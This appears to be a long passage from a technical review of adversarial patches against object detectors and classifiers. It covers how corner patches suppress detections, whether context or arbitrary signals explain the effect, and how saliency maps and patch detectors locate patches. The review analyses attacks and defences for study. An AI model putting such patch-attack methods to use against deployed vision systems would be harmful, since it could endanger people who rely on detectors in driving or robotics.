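In DETR and similar transformer detectors, the claim that a patch distracts the detector can be taken literally. In each attention head, a query's cross-attention weights across the image sum to one, so any weight the patch gains must come from other locations. An analyst could measure how much of the person query's weight falls on the person with the patch in place, and again with a plain square of the same size instead. A clearly lower weight with the patch would show that it had drawn attention away. Showing that this loss of attention hid the person would take a further experiment, such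 as restoring the original weights by hand.

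## Testing whether a distant patch works through context

When a patch sits on a person, some of the damage may come from covering the person. A patch in the corner of the image avoids that complication, but doesn't explain how such distant pixels can affect the object's score. Saha and colleagues attribute the effect to context, meaning the detector's use of an object's surroundings. They used their DetGrad-CAM maps to see how much of the influence on a detection came from outside its box. They then tested the explanation by retraining the detector to depend less on that outside area and checking whether the patch became weaker.

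### The corner patch and its controls

The patch measured 100 × 100 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, just under 6% of the area, and always sat in the top-left corner. The measure was again mean average precision. For each class, the tester ranks the detector's boxes by confidence score and goes down the list, calculating precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) after each box. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and the final figure is the mean over the 20 classes.

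Saha and colleagues tested each class only on images in which none of its objects overlapped the patch, and they ignored false detections on the patch itself. The patch therefore couldn't lower the score by covering objects or by causing false detections on itself. Both effects make the scores Lee and Kolter reported for their patch harder to interpret.

The adversarial patch cut YOLOv2's score from 76.04% on clean images to 55.42%. Harmless patches in the same corner barely changed the score, which was 76.33% with a white square, 76.20% with random noise and 75.93% with an out-of-context patch. The optimised pattern must therefore be responsible for the drop. Smaller adversarial patches reduced the score less, to 66.79% at 75 pixels wide and 73.77% at 50 pixels wide.

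These figures include boxes with scores as low as 0.005, so they fall both when the detector loses a correct box and when it keeps the box but ranks it below wrong ones. Some objects may also have kept a box with the wrong label, since the attack lowered only the class probability.

### Penalising influence from outside the box

The retraining adds a term to YOLOv2's usual loss. For each detection, it measures the size of the gradient at every cell of the network's 16th layer:

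β(*i*, *j*) = Σ*ₖ* |∂*y*/∂A*ₖ*(*i*, *j*)|

Here *y* is the detection's class confidence and A*ₖ* is the feature map of channel *k*. Dividing each β by the total over all cells gives shares that sum to one. The added loss is minus the sum of the shares inside the object's box. If 70% of the gradient lies inside the box, the loss is −0.7, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when all of it does. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also penalises regions outside the box that lower the score, which a DetGrad-CAM map would leave blank.

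For the main comparison, Saha and colleagues made one universal patch per class, optimising it on half of the images and testing it on the other half. They attacked the ordinary and retrained models separately, so the retrained model faced patches designed for it. They also tried three other ways of limiting context:

| Model | No patch (%) | Universal patch (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
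| Gradient penalty at layer 16 | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Later filters cut to 1 × 1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | None |
| Gradient penalty at the input pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.83 |
| Training on out-of-context images | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |

The penalty at layer 16 removed nearly half of the patch's effect and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. This is much better evidence than the maps alone. The training did not guarantee that a newly optimised patch would do less harm. The retrained model's DetGrad-CAM maps also showed less influence from the surroundings, but this was expected because the training directly reduced the gradients used to compute them.

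The penalty may have left half of the effect in place because the first 16 layers have already mixed neighbouring pixels, so a cell inside the box can carry some influence from outside it. Another possible reason is that a gradient describes only small changes, whereas a patch replaces its pixels completely. Saha and colleagues similarly point out that defences which constrain the network's response to input pixels assume the attacked image stays close to the original. This might explain why the penalty at the pixels worked so badly, though they didn't test that.

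### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a value in the network is the region of the image whose pixels can affect that value. A 3 × 3 filter combines each cell with its neighbours, so each layer of these filters widens the receptive field. A 1 × 1 filter uses only the cell itself, so it leaves the receptive field unchanged. To make the 1 × 1 model, Saha and colleagues reduced every filter after layer 16 to 1 × 1, and the corner patch stopped working.

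*DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defences, gives a limit on how many cells a patch can reach along one dimension of a feature grid:

cells reached ≤ (*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*, rounded up

where *p* is the width of the patch, *r* the width of the receptive field and *s* the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. Take a 100-pixel patch and YOLOv2's final grid, where *s* is 32. If the receptive field were 100 pixels wide, the patch could reach at most 7 of the 13 cells in a row. At 300 pixels it could reach all 13.

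The 1 × 1 model lost 17.3 points on clean images, but we shouldn't attribute the whole loss to missing context, because a narrow receptive field also prevents a cell from covering the whole of a large object. The model lost 33.9 points on sofas and 33.1 on trains but only 6.2 on bottles, which suggests that much of the loss came from object size. Classifiers sometimes tolerate small receptive fields better. *PatchGuard* (2020) cites BagNet-17, which performs about as well as AlexNet even though each of its features covers only 17 × 17 pixels. However, *PatchCURE* (2023) notes that larger receptive fields normally improve accuracy when there is enough training data.

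### Why a path is weaker than contextual reasoning

The retraining results show that the patch needs some chain of computation from the corner to the object's score. Saha and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the patch exploits contextual reasoning, which usually means using learned relations between objects and scenes, such as that trains stand on tracks. With a wide receptive field, a detector can learn such relations, but signals unrelated to any scene can also reach the object's score.

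Consider an invented detector with this person score:

score = 4 × torso + 0.5 × street − 2 × *z*

The detector learned the street term because people often appear in streets. The feature *z* is an odd texture that rarely occurs in photographs, so its weight hardly mattered in training. An ordinary street scene with torso = 1, street = 1 and *z* = 0 scores 4.5. Removing the street entirely lowers the score to 4.0, so a detector that keeps boxes scoring above 3 still finds the person. Adding a corner patch that raises *z* to 1 in the original scene lowers the score from 4.5 to 2.5, and the detector misses the person. A white or noisy square that leaves *z* at 0 doesn't change the score.

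A penalty on outside influence would shrink the weights of both street and *z*. The patch would become less effective whichever term it used, so the retraining experiment can't show which one it was. Cutting the receptive field can't show this either, because it removes both terms.

The out-of-context training looks more promising. Saha and colleagues cropped objects from some photographs, pasted them into others and trained YOLOv2 on the results. They didn't narrow the filters, yet the patch lowered this model's accuracy by only 5.32 points. The model's lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, since the model with the penalty at the pixels had almost the same clean accuracy and lost 16.83 points. This is probably the paper's best evidence for learned relations. But because the surroundings didn't help predict objects during training, the detector may have learned to give them less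 weight, which would weaken the whole path, including *z*. The paper doesn't report how much gradient still fell outside the boxes for this model, which would help settle the question.

The results for individual classes are also inconclusive. In the tests where each image had its own patch, scores fell by 35.3 points for trains and 34.2 for aeroplanes, which both have very typical surroundings, but by only 5.1 for dining tables, whose surroundings are also very typical.

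### Patches that carry arbitrary signals

Research on semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, shows that changing distant context can alter how a model labels an object. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, added faint noise to the static parts of street scenes to make the model label cars and pedestrians as background. When the noise could come right up to the objects, it succeeded on 64% of the targeted pixels in FCN, a simple convolutional network, and on 90% in PSANet, which connects every location to every other. When the noise had to stay at least 100 pixels away, the rates were 0% for FCN and 65% for PSANet. The two networks share a ResNet backbone, so the difference probably comes from how they combine distant information.

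Nakka and Salzmann attribute a patch's effect on pixels it doesn't cover to the wider receptive fields that come with using context. Their explanation concerns how the noise's influence reaches those pixels, and the noise in their experiments doesn't have to resemble a meaningful scene. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also shows a patch causing errors outside the area it covers.

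Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a more revealing attack in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*. They put a 150 × 150 patch in the lower right corner and optimised it to make the model output stripes of randomly chosen labels across the image. The overlap between the output and the stripes, where 100% would be a perfect match, was 4.67% for a network without attention, 26.11% for one with attention limited to local windows and 64.21% for one with global attention. Learned relations between objects and scenes would not produce random stripes, so the network with global attention must have passed on a largely arbitrary signal.

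These three networks differ in more than their attention, but Yuan and colleagues also report some closer comparisons. A convolutional network with an added global attention layer reached 38.66%, while a transformer-style network with pooling in place of attention reached only 9.47%.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked the detector DETR with a patch that made the key at one image location, the vector that queries are compared with, closely match all the queries. This drew the queries' attention to that location, and the detector missed the remaining objects. The patch diverts information directly, without any cue about which objects belong in the scene.

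In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced in more detail how a patch's effect spreads, although in a robot's visual encoder rather than a detector. They optimised a corner patch covering about 6.5% of the input to change the encoder's output as much as possible, with no object classes, labels or tasks in the objective. The share of the squared change outside the patch's area rose from 0.7% just before the encoder's attention layer to 70.8% just after it. For a random patch, the share rose only from 0.7% to 0.8%.

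An attention layer adds up vectors V, which hold what each location supplies, using weights A, which determine how much each location draws from every other. If a patch changes both, the change in the sum AV is:

Δ(AV) = A ΔV + ΔA V + ΔA ΔV

The last term was the largest for the adversarial patch, so the effect came mainly from the two changes acting together. A map of attention weights alone would have missed part of the mechanism. Lu and colleagues left the patch in the image and restored either the clean weights or the clean vectors, and the change outside the patch's area shrank greatly in both cases. This test identifies the path more precisely than retraining does, because the network and the patch stay the same.

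The signal also appears to depend little on the scene. Locations outside the patch all shifted in nearly the same direction by nearly the same amount, and much of the shift recurred in observations from other tasks. The patch reduced a robot controller's success rate from 97.65% to zero over 40 simulated tasks, while a random patch left it at 81.45%.

### Detectors do learn about scenes

Detectors may still use learned context. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) changed the backgrounds of objects while preserving the objects' appearance, and tested five detectors, including YOLO26 and three transformer detectors. With natural backgrounds behind single objects, misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector.

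Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked the object-background pairs by how often the class and the type of scene occur together in a large photo collection. The share of objects with at least one well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5% in the least compatible fifth, 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. When a candidate existed both before and after the background changed, its score hardly moved. They suggest that a pasted object in a familiar setting may violate the lighting, scale or arrangement the detector expects. Unaltered photographs showed the same U-shaped pattern, but more weakly.

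Zlotnikov and colleagues cite the corner patch as further evidence that detectors depend on context, but their own results cast doubt on a simple version of that explanation. Replacing the whole background with a plain colour lowered their summary measure of average precision by only about 5% on average, whereas the corner patch lowered YOLOv2's score by 27% while leaving 94% of the image untouched. The detectors and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the patch does more than remove helpful context. It may also add misleading evidence about the scene, or a signal unrelated to the scene.

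Researchers still often describe patches beside an object in terms of context. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents patches placed around a vehicle as an attempt to manipulate contextual information. That explains why someone might put a patch there, but showing that the patch works by manipulating context requires a separate test.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

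The two explanations predict different results in at least four experiments:

| Experiment | The patch uses learned object-scene relations | The patch sends an arbitrary signal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the object and patch, and swap the background | The effect depends on the scene | The effect is similar in most scenes |
| Replace the patch with crops of ordinary photographs | Crops from unsuitable scenes do harm | Few crops do harm |
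| Optimise a patch at the top centre to hide objects on the left but not on the right | The patch mostly fails | The patch can work |
| Remove object-scene relations from the training images but keep the receptive field wide | The patch weakens | The patch still works |

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) provides a precedent for the background swap, using backdoor triggers, which are patterns that a model has been secretly trained to respond to. The detector's confidence in triggers stayed steady across backgrounds, while its confidence in ordinary objects fluctuated. An adversarial patch with an equally steady effect would look more like an arbitrary signal. The test needs scenes of low, medium and high compatibility because, given the U-shaped pattern, comparing only the two extremes could miss a real dependence on the scene.

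The out-of-context control is a small start on the photograph test. It lowered the score by only 0.11 points, which is weak evidence against learned relations, but a search through thousands of crops might find more harmful ones.

In the left-right test, a patch must hide dogs on the left of the image and spare those on the right, a result that no scene would imply. Saha and colleagues came close to this with a targeted attack, in which a corner patch had to make the detector label existing objects as a class absent from the image. Mean average precision, measured against these false labels, rose from zero to 18.61%. Context could still explain this result if the patch imitated a scene typical of the new class, but that explanation wouldn't work for a patch that passed the left-right test.

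The training test would be the most informative but take the most work. Zlotnikov and colleagues already have suitable images. They retrained YOLO with about 11,000 altered ones, including background swaps, and it missed fewer objects even in unaltered photographs, but they didn't attack it with patches. Anyone who does should first check that pixels far from an object can still change its score as much as before. If they can't, the retraining may have reduced the detector's sensitivity to distant pixels in general, not just its use of context.

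## Measuring whether a map finds a patch known to be the cause

A patched image lets us check a saliency map against a known cause, which most images don't allow because nobody knows which regions the network used. The patched image differs from the original only in the patch's pixels, so if the prediction changes, those pixels caused the change. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used this known cause to test Grad-CAM on classifiers. They computed the map for the new, wrong label and argued that a reliable map should highlight the patch.

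Other researchers have created images where the cause of the label is known by changing the network's training. *SPADE* (2023) uses networks that have learned to give a particular label whenever a "Trojan" patch is present, so the rest of the image should hold little evidence for that label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) trains bird classifiers on photographs with planted artefacts. An adversarial patch doesn't require this training, so it can test a map on the ordinary network that people use.

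### Heat share and its baseline

Heat share is the fraction of a map's total value that lies inside the patch. Subramanya and colleagues call it the "energy ratio":

heat share = (sum of map values inside the patch) / (sum of all map values)

The images were 224 × 224 pixels and the patches 64 × 64, or 8.2% of the area. The baseline is therefore a heat share of 8.2%, which a uniform map would have. A share close to this means the map has not singled out the patch, and a share well below it means the map assigns the patch less importance than an average region.

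The formula works for Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM maps have no negative values. In a signed map, positive and negative values cancel. If the torso sums to 6, the patch to −5 and everything else to zero, the total is 1 and the patch's heat share is −500%. Using absolute values gives a more sensible 5/11, or 45%.

Heat share can also be high when a map marks only a small part of the patch. *SPADE* avoids this by scoring the order of the pixels instead of their values. Its measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random pixel inside the patch ranks above a random pixel outside it, so a random map would score about 0.5. A map with one extremely hot pixel on an otherwise cold patch could have a heat share of 90% and an AUC below 0.5.

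### Ordinary patches on ordinary classifiers

Subramanya and colleagues put the patch in a top corner, where it would seldom cover the main object. They tested 50,000 ImageNet images on VGG19 and 5,000 on the other two networks.

| Network | What the patch had to do | Success (%) | Heat share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Force a randomly chosen label | 99.98 | 76.26 |
| VGG19 | Remove the right label | 99.94 | 50.87 |
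| ResNet-34 | Force a randomly chosen label | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | Force a randomly chosen label | 99.9 | 71.3 |

These heat shares are six to nine times the baseline, so on average Grad-CAM does find this kind of patch. The patch's corner position doesn't explain the high shares. In a related test on VGG19, a patch in the top-left corner had a heat share of 76.96%, while an equal area in the top-right corner had 1.65%.

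The 50.87% may be partly correct, even though it looks like a worse result. When a patch only has to remove the right label, the network may predict a similar one. In *Jujutsu*, a method for detecting patches, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021) point out that such an attack may only turn one dog breed into another. The dog's own ears and fur would then support the new label, so a faithful map should highlight them.

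### Patches that the map missed

The averages hide some complete failures. Subramanya and colleagues also tested a version of VGG19 that its developers had trained with outlines of the objects, specifically to improve its Grad-CAM maps. We might expect the maps of this attention-supervised network to be the most reliable of all. For each of the 20 classes in the PASCAL VOC collection, they made one patch that had to force that label on images not used to make it. These were ordinary patches, optimised only to change the prediction. A selection of the results:

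| Label the patch had to force | Success (%) | Heat share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 100 | 98.2 |
| Cow | 100 | 94.4 |
| Person | 99.8 | 78.6 |
| Cat | 99.8 | 48.4 |
| Horse | 99.9 | 16.9 |
| Plant | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| Bus | 92.6 | 0.0 |

The mean heat share over all 20 classes is about 70%, but this obscures large differences between classes. The "plant" and "bus" patches scored far below the 8.2% baseline, even though each forced its label on more than 90% of images. An analyst looking at the "bus" maps would have seen no sign of the patch and attributed the label to some other part of the picture. Attack strength doesn't explain the differences, since the "horse" patch succeeded slightly more often than the "person" patch but had about a fifth of its heat share.

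Subramanya and colleagues remark in a figure caption that Grad-CAM already missed one ordinary patch, but they don't say why. There are several possible reasons:

- Averaging the gradients may have given the patch's cells a negative total and so left them blank, the reverse of the error in the 2 by 2 example.
- Convolutions may have carried the patch's influence into other cells before the layer that the map shows.
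- The patch may have worked mainly by lowering the scores of the other classes, which a map of the "bus" score can't show.
- The "bus" maps may have had no positive values anywhere. Heat share is then zero divided by zero, and software may report this as 0.

Occluding Patch, which makes occlusion maps with a small black box, found more of the cause. On the attention-supervised network, with a separate patch made for each image, its average heat share was 80.44%, compared with 37.90% for Grad-CAM. The network evidently depended heavily on those patches, so Grad-CAM's low figure says more about Grad-CAM than about the network. (The comparison doesn't cover the "bus" patch in the table.)

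The maps missed these patches even though nobody had tried to hide them. Researchers have shown that patches can also be designed to barely show up in the map.

### Does the test apply to hidden people?

All of these results come from classifiers, and in each case the map explained the label that the patch promoted. A patch that hides a person lowers the explained score, so if the map keeps only positive values, the patch's share of the heat can be zero even when the method worked correctly. The analyst should instead calculate the patch's share of the negative values. If the signed values in a map of the hidden person's box sum to 6 on the torso, −1 on the road and −5 on the patch, that share is 5/6, or 83%.

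Another solution is to explain a quantity that rises when the detection disappears. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks*, did this with YOLOv5 on driving videos. The method computes the mean squared difference between the detector's output for the current frame and its output half a second earlier. This difference averaged 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when a patch had entered the scene. If the difference is large, the method computes its gradient at every pixel, adds up the gradients in 20 × 20 pixel squares, and masks the squares with unusually high totals.

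Masking raised mean average precision on the attacked videos from 0.22 to 0.36, while the undefended detector scored 0.46 on clean videos. The map must therefore have found at least part of the patch in many frames. But Mu didn't report a heat share, so we can't tell whether the remaining loss came from patches that the map missed or from frames where the first comparison raised no alarm. The difference between clean frames is also already more than half of the difference with a patch. Ordinary traffic changes the output too, and a map of that change can highlight a passing car.

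The same problem arises with robots. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) computes gradients of a mismatch between the camera image and the robot's sensed position. The gradients were high on both the patch and the real robot, so the method has to mask out the robot's expected position before finding the patch.

### When the patch is only part of the cause

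The patch is known to cause the change in the prediction, but the new prediction may depend on both the patch and the rest of the image. For example, a network might give a high "bus" score only when the image contains both the patch and a road. Adding the patch changes the label to "bus", but removing the road would change it back. A faithful map of the "bus" score should therefore highlight both, and a heat share of 50% for the patch would be reasonable.

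There is evidence that a patch's surroundings affect how well it works. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, tested patches across ImageNet images and found systematic hot spots where small patches did unusual harm. Using object outlines to choose positions raised success rates by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed positions. The patch's pixels alone therefore don't determine its effect, though some of the difference between positions may come from what the patch covers.

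This objection is a good reason not to treat 100% as the correct heat share, or to conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful on DenseNet-121 at 71.3% than on ResNet-34 at 61.9%. But it doesn't justify the "bus" maps. One fixed pattern produced that label in 92.6% of images with varied contents, so it must have contributed something in nearly all of them. A heat share of zero is then wrong however we divide the credit, unless the share was actually undefined. So the test is much better at identifying bad maps than at ranking good ones.

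### What patch detectors add

Several defences threshold a heat map to look for patches, which gives us many more cases where the patch's location is known. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, computed Grad-CAM for the predicted label and kept every region above 15% of the map's maximum. In one face-recognition example, the region they kept covered both the trigger and the real face. They therefore subtracted regions that also scored highly for other likely labels, then pasted what remained onto other images to see whether it changed those images' labels too. The method detected 333 of 338 successful patches on VGG-16, with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images.

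Those patches covered about a quarter of the image. When Chen and colleagues retested SentiNet on ResNet-50 with patches covering 5% to 7%, it detected only 73% of them. They blame the subtraction, which deletes the patch if it is also hot for the other labels. They also found that the hottest point of a gradient map could lie on a harmless object, so their own method averages each point with its neighbours before choosing the peak. This method detected 96.9% of the same kind of patches, but had very limited success with patches that only remove the right label.

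A map could miss much of the patch and still achieve a high detection rate. Chen and colleagues draw a box around the map's peak that covers about 20% of the image, roughly three to four times the area of the patch. Masking three quarters of the suspected region was enough to change the forced label in over 99.9% of attacked images.

These methods also depend on where they set the threshold. Liang and colleagues' greying test had the same weakness, since it worked only within a certain range of percentages. An invented example shows why. Suppose a clean activation map has 100 cells with a value of 4 and 5 cells with a value of 10, and a patch adds 10 cells with a value of 20. The detector counts the cells above some fraction of the map's maximum:

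| Threshold (fraction of the maximum) | Cells counted, clean | Cells counted, patched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 115 |
| 0.3 | 105 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the two images are easy to tell apart because the patch raises the maximum and pushes the ordinary cells below the threshold. At 0.1 and 0.9, they look similar. The useful range would be different for another network or set of photographs.

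Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, avoid choosing a threshold by using 20 of them, from 0 to 0.95 of the maximum. Their method has four steps:

1. Add up the activations of all channels in the network's first convolutional layer, which gives one map.
2. At each threshold, mark the cells that reach it.
3. Group neighbouring marked cells into clusters, and record the number of marked cells, the number of clusters, the average distance between cells within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.
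4. Feed the resulting four curves to a small network, which decides whether the image contains a patch.

They trained the small network on images with one patch and tested it on images with one, two or four. The table gives its accuracy on successful attacks and clean images together. Themis, an earlier method, also uses first-layer activations but has a fixed threshold and assumes a single patch.

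| Attack | SpaNN (%) | Themis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, one patch per person | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| YOLOv2, two patches per person | 95.1 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-50, one patch | 96.7 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-50, two patches | 96.6 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50, four patches | 97.3 | 57.8 |

SpaNN's advantage is clearest for multi-patch attacks on a classifier. Its lead in the first row is weak evidence, because the test patch succeeded on only 66 of the 288 images (22.9%). If the test paired these with an equal number of clean images, the lead amounts to three images.

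Even with many thresholds, the curves differ between datasets and networks, so the small network needs retraining for each new setting. Byrd Victorica and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. The number of thresholds mattered more on some datasets than on others. Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, using 20 thresholds instead of 4 raised overall accuracy from 95.0% to 97.6% on one collection of photographs of people and from 88.0% to 95.7% on PASCAL VOC.

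Defences that mask suspicious regions also mark harmless ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* measures the effect on clean images with 11 detectors. Average precision for people was 92.70% without a defence, 90.99% with Z-Mask, which looks for unusually strong activations, and 87.86% with Jedi, which looks for regions with a lot of irregular detail.

On the same YOLOv2 test, SpaNN's accuracy was 92.1% when the patch failed to hide anyone, slightly higher than when it worked. The pattern was the same in both groups, and a first-layer cell responds only to a small neighbourhood of pixels, so the patch probably produced much the same activations whether or not the person disappeared. Strong activations can therefore be evidence that a patch is present without being evidence that it had any effect. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by gradients, so some of the heat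 on a successful patch may come from activations that would be there even if the patch had failed. An analyst could check this by comparing the patch's share of the heat in images where it hid the person and images where it didn't.

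## Checking an explanation by changing the image and the model

Even a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network, could produce a heat map that is bright over the patch, because patches are full of sharp edges. An analyst should therefore check that the map depends on the person detector at all before asking whether it correctly explains a missed person. The next step is to test the claim about the patch itself by masking parts of the image or overwriting values inside the network.

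### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replace a trained network's weights with random ones and compute the map again. They randomise the layers cumulatively, from the output back towards the image, and also individually. In the second, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a copy of the network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That copy does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces similar maps for the original network and for one altered in either way, its maps can't explain what the original learned.

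Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. For a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, Guided Backprop produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained weights and with completely random ones.

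Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other methods. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients over scaled copies of the image. The outline of a bird was still visible in both kinds of map after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and a rank correlation that ignored sign detected this similarity. With the sign included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The shape of the map came largely from the picture, while the signs came from the trained weights. This matters for suppression because an analyst who displays only the size of the values discards the part that depended on the model.

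Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, compares the local brightness and pattern of two images. On SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for the classifier Inception v3 stayed among the most similar, along with those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly because a coarse, smooth map has little local pattern to lose.

### Did the choice of images decide the result?

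Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the tasks confounded these results. One of the datasets, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits on an empty background. Because the digit is the only thing in the picture, even a random network's map might reasonably highlight it, as the trained network's map should. The two maps would then look alike without any fault in the method. Many ImageNet photographs show one centred object and could have the same problem.

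In causal terms, the task affects both what the trained model learns and which images the analyst uses for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps over several tasks *t*:

difference for image *x* = Σ*ₜ* [S(*x*; M*ₜ*) − S(*x*; M′)] × Pr(*t* | *x*)

Here S is the saliency map, M*ₜ* is the network trained on task *t*, and M′ is the random network. They then built tasks in which the trained and random networks should produce different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the whole ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

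Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. For the espresso and the baboon, the random network's maps covered both photographs, while the trained network's maps covered only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to tell one method from another. The original failures are still a reason for caution, because they didn't test Grad-CAM and a method that responds to the model on one task may not respond to it on another.

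Patched images can easily have the same problem as the digits. If a patch hid the person from the trained detector, a correct map for that detector highlights the patch. The random detector's map may highlight it too, because it is the most vivid thing in the picture. One way to address this is to add an equally vivid but harmless square to the scene. If the trained detector's map marks that square as strongly as the patch, the method isn't distinguishing what influenced the detector from what looks vivid.

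### The same tests on detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three detectors to test Guided Backprop, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each. They judged the maps for 15 COCO images by eye on six criteria, including whether the random detector's map resembled an edge detector's output and whether it still singled out the object. A map that changed in all the expected ways scored 7, the maximum.

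| Detector | Guided Backprop, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The detector mattered more than the saliency method, which made a difference only for Faster R-CNN. This is partly because Guided Backprop differs from the plain gradient only in discarding negative gradients at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the two methods are identical there. In Faster R-CNN, the guided maps developed a checkerboard pattern that persisted as the weights were randomized.

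The paper's overall finding is unclear. According to its results section, every method passes the weight test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes, and it passes both tests. Yet Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained on images of marine debris, and no method failed it. They didn't test Grad-CAM, and 15 images judged by eye are weak evidence for any ranking. The results are still a good reason to run the test on the detector under attack instead of relying on a pass from another network.

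### Why a pass doesn't establish faithfulness

Random noise would score about as well as possible on the weight test, even though it ignores both the image and the model. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for SSIM in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. SSIM contains a term for the covariance between the two maps, and two unrelated noise maps have an expected covariance of zero, which makes their similarity about as low as it can be. Noise would therefore score better than a method that produces clear, stable maps. Binder and colleagues think this is why noisy gradient methods do so well.

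They also found that the randomisation test disagreed with an occlusion test, which works much like the deletion test. Guided Backprop did poorly under randomisation but clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients under occlusion. One reason is that randomising the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. A channel with strong activations will probably still contribute strongly through random weights, so even a faithful map should keep some of its shape. If a patch stays highlighted after the top layers are randomised, that does not prove the method is broken.

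Mu used Guided Backprop to help find patches in the driving defence that recovered some of the lost detections. The method may be better than its test result suggests, or it may work like an edge detector and find patches because they have many edges.

The randomisation test also cannot detect whether a map has the wrong sign. If a method reversed every value in a correct signed map, it would do so for both the trained and random networks. The correlation between their maps would stay the same, so the reversed map would pass as easily as the correct one, even though it would show a suppressing patch as support for the person. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore claims too much when it takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

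### Masking the hot region

The next test changes the image but not the model. Suppose an analyst records the score of one person's candidate box in each of five versions of a photograph. The scores are invented.

| Image | Person-box score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 |
| Patched | 0.10 |
| Grey square in the patch's place | 0.81 |
| Patched, hottest region of the map masked | 0.78 |
| Patched, random region of equal size masked | 0.12 |

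The patch lowers the score by 0.76 and the grey square by only 0.05, so covering the person can't be the main cause of the drop. Masking the hottest region of the map raises the score from 0.10 to 0.78, so something in that region was lowering it. Masking a random region adds only 0.02, which rules out that any mask would have helped. A mask placed exactly over the patch should raise the score to about 0.81, the same as with the grey square, so masking the hottest region recovered 0.68 of a possible 0.71.

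Most of the explanation is still missing, because masking would restore the box whether the patch created a phantom person, lowered objectness or sent an arbitrary signal. Reading objectness and the person score separately for all five images would narrow down these possibilities. The recovery also doesn't confirm the map's sign, as Liang and colleagues' greying test showed.

The map may not have contributed anything, because an edge detector or a map from a detector with random weights might have picked the same region. The analyst should mask the regions these two methods pick as well. If doing so also brings the score back to 0.78, the experiment has only confirmed where the patch was, which the analyst already knew.

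*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a real counterpart, the Themis defence, which masks the area of strongest first-layer activations. Masking raised the detection rate for patched objects from 17.9% to 72.8%, while the rate for unpatched objects fell only to 97.4%. The result for unpatched objects shows that the masks themselves do little harm, but it doesn't replace a control that masks a random area of the patched images. Themis also finds the region without computing how anything influences a person score, so a successful recovery is weak evidence for a map meant to explain that score.

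A single random mask may land on empty sky, so the analyst should draw many and report the spread of the results. If the hot region covers a third of the person, the random masks should cover about a third as well, without touching the patch.

### When the mask is the problem

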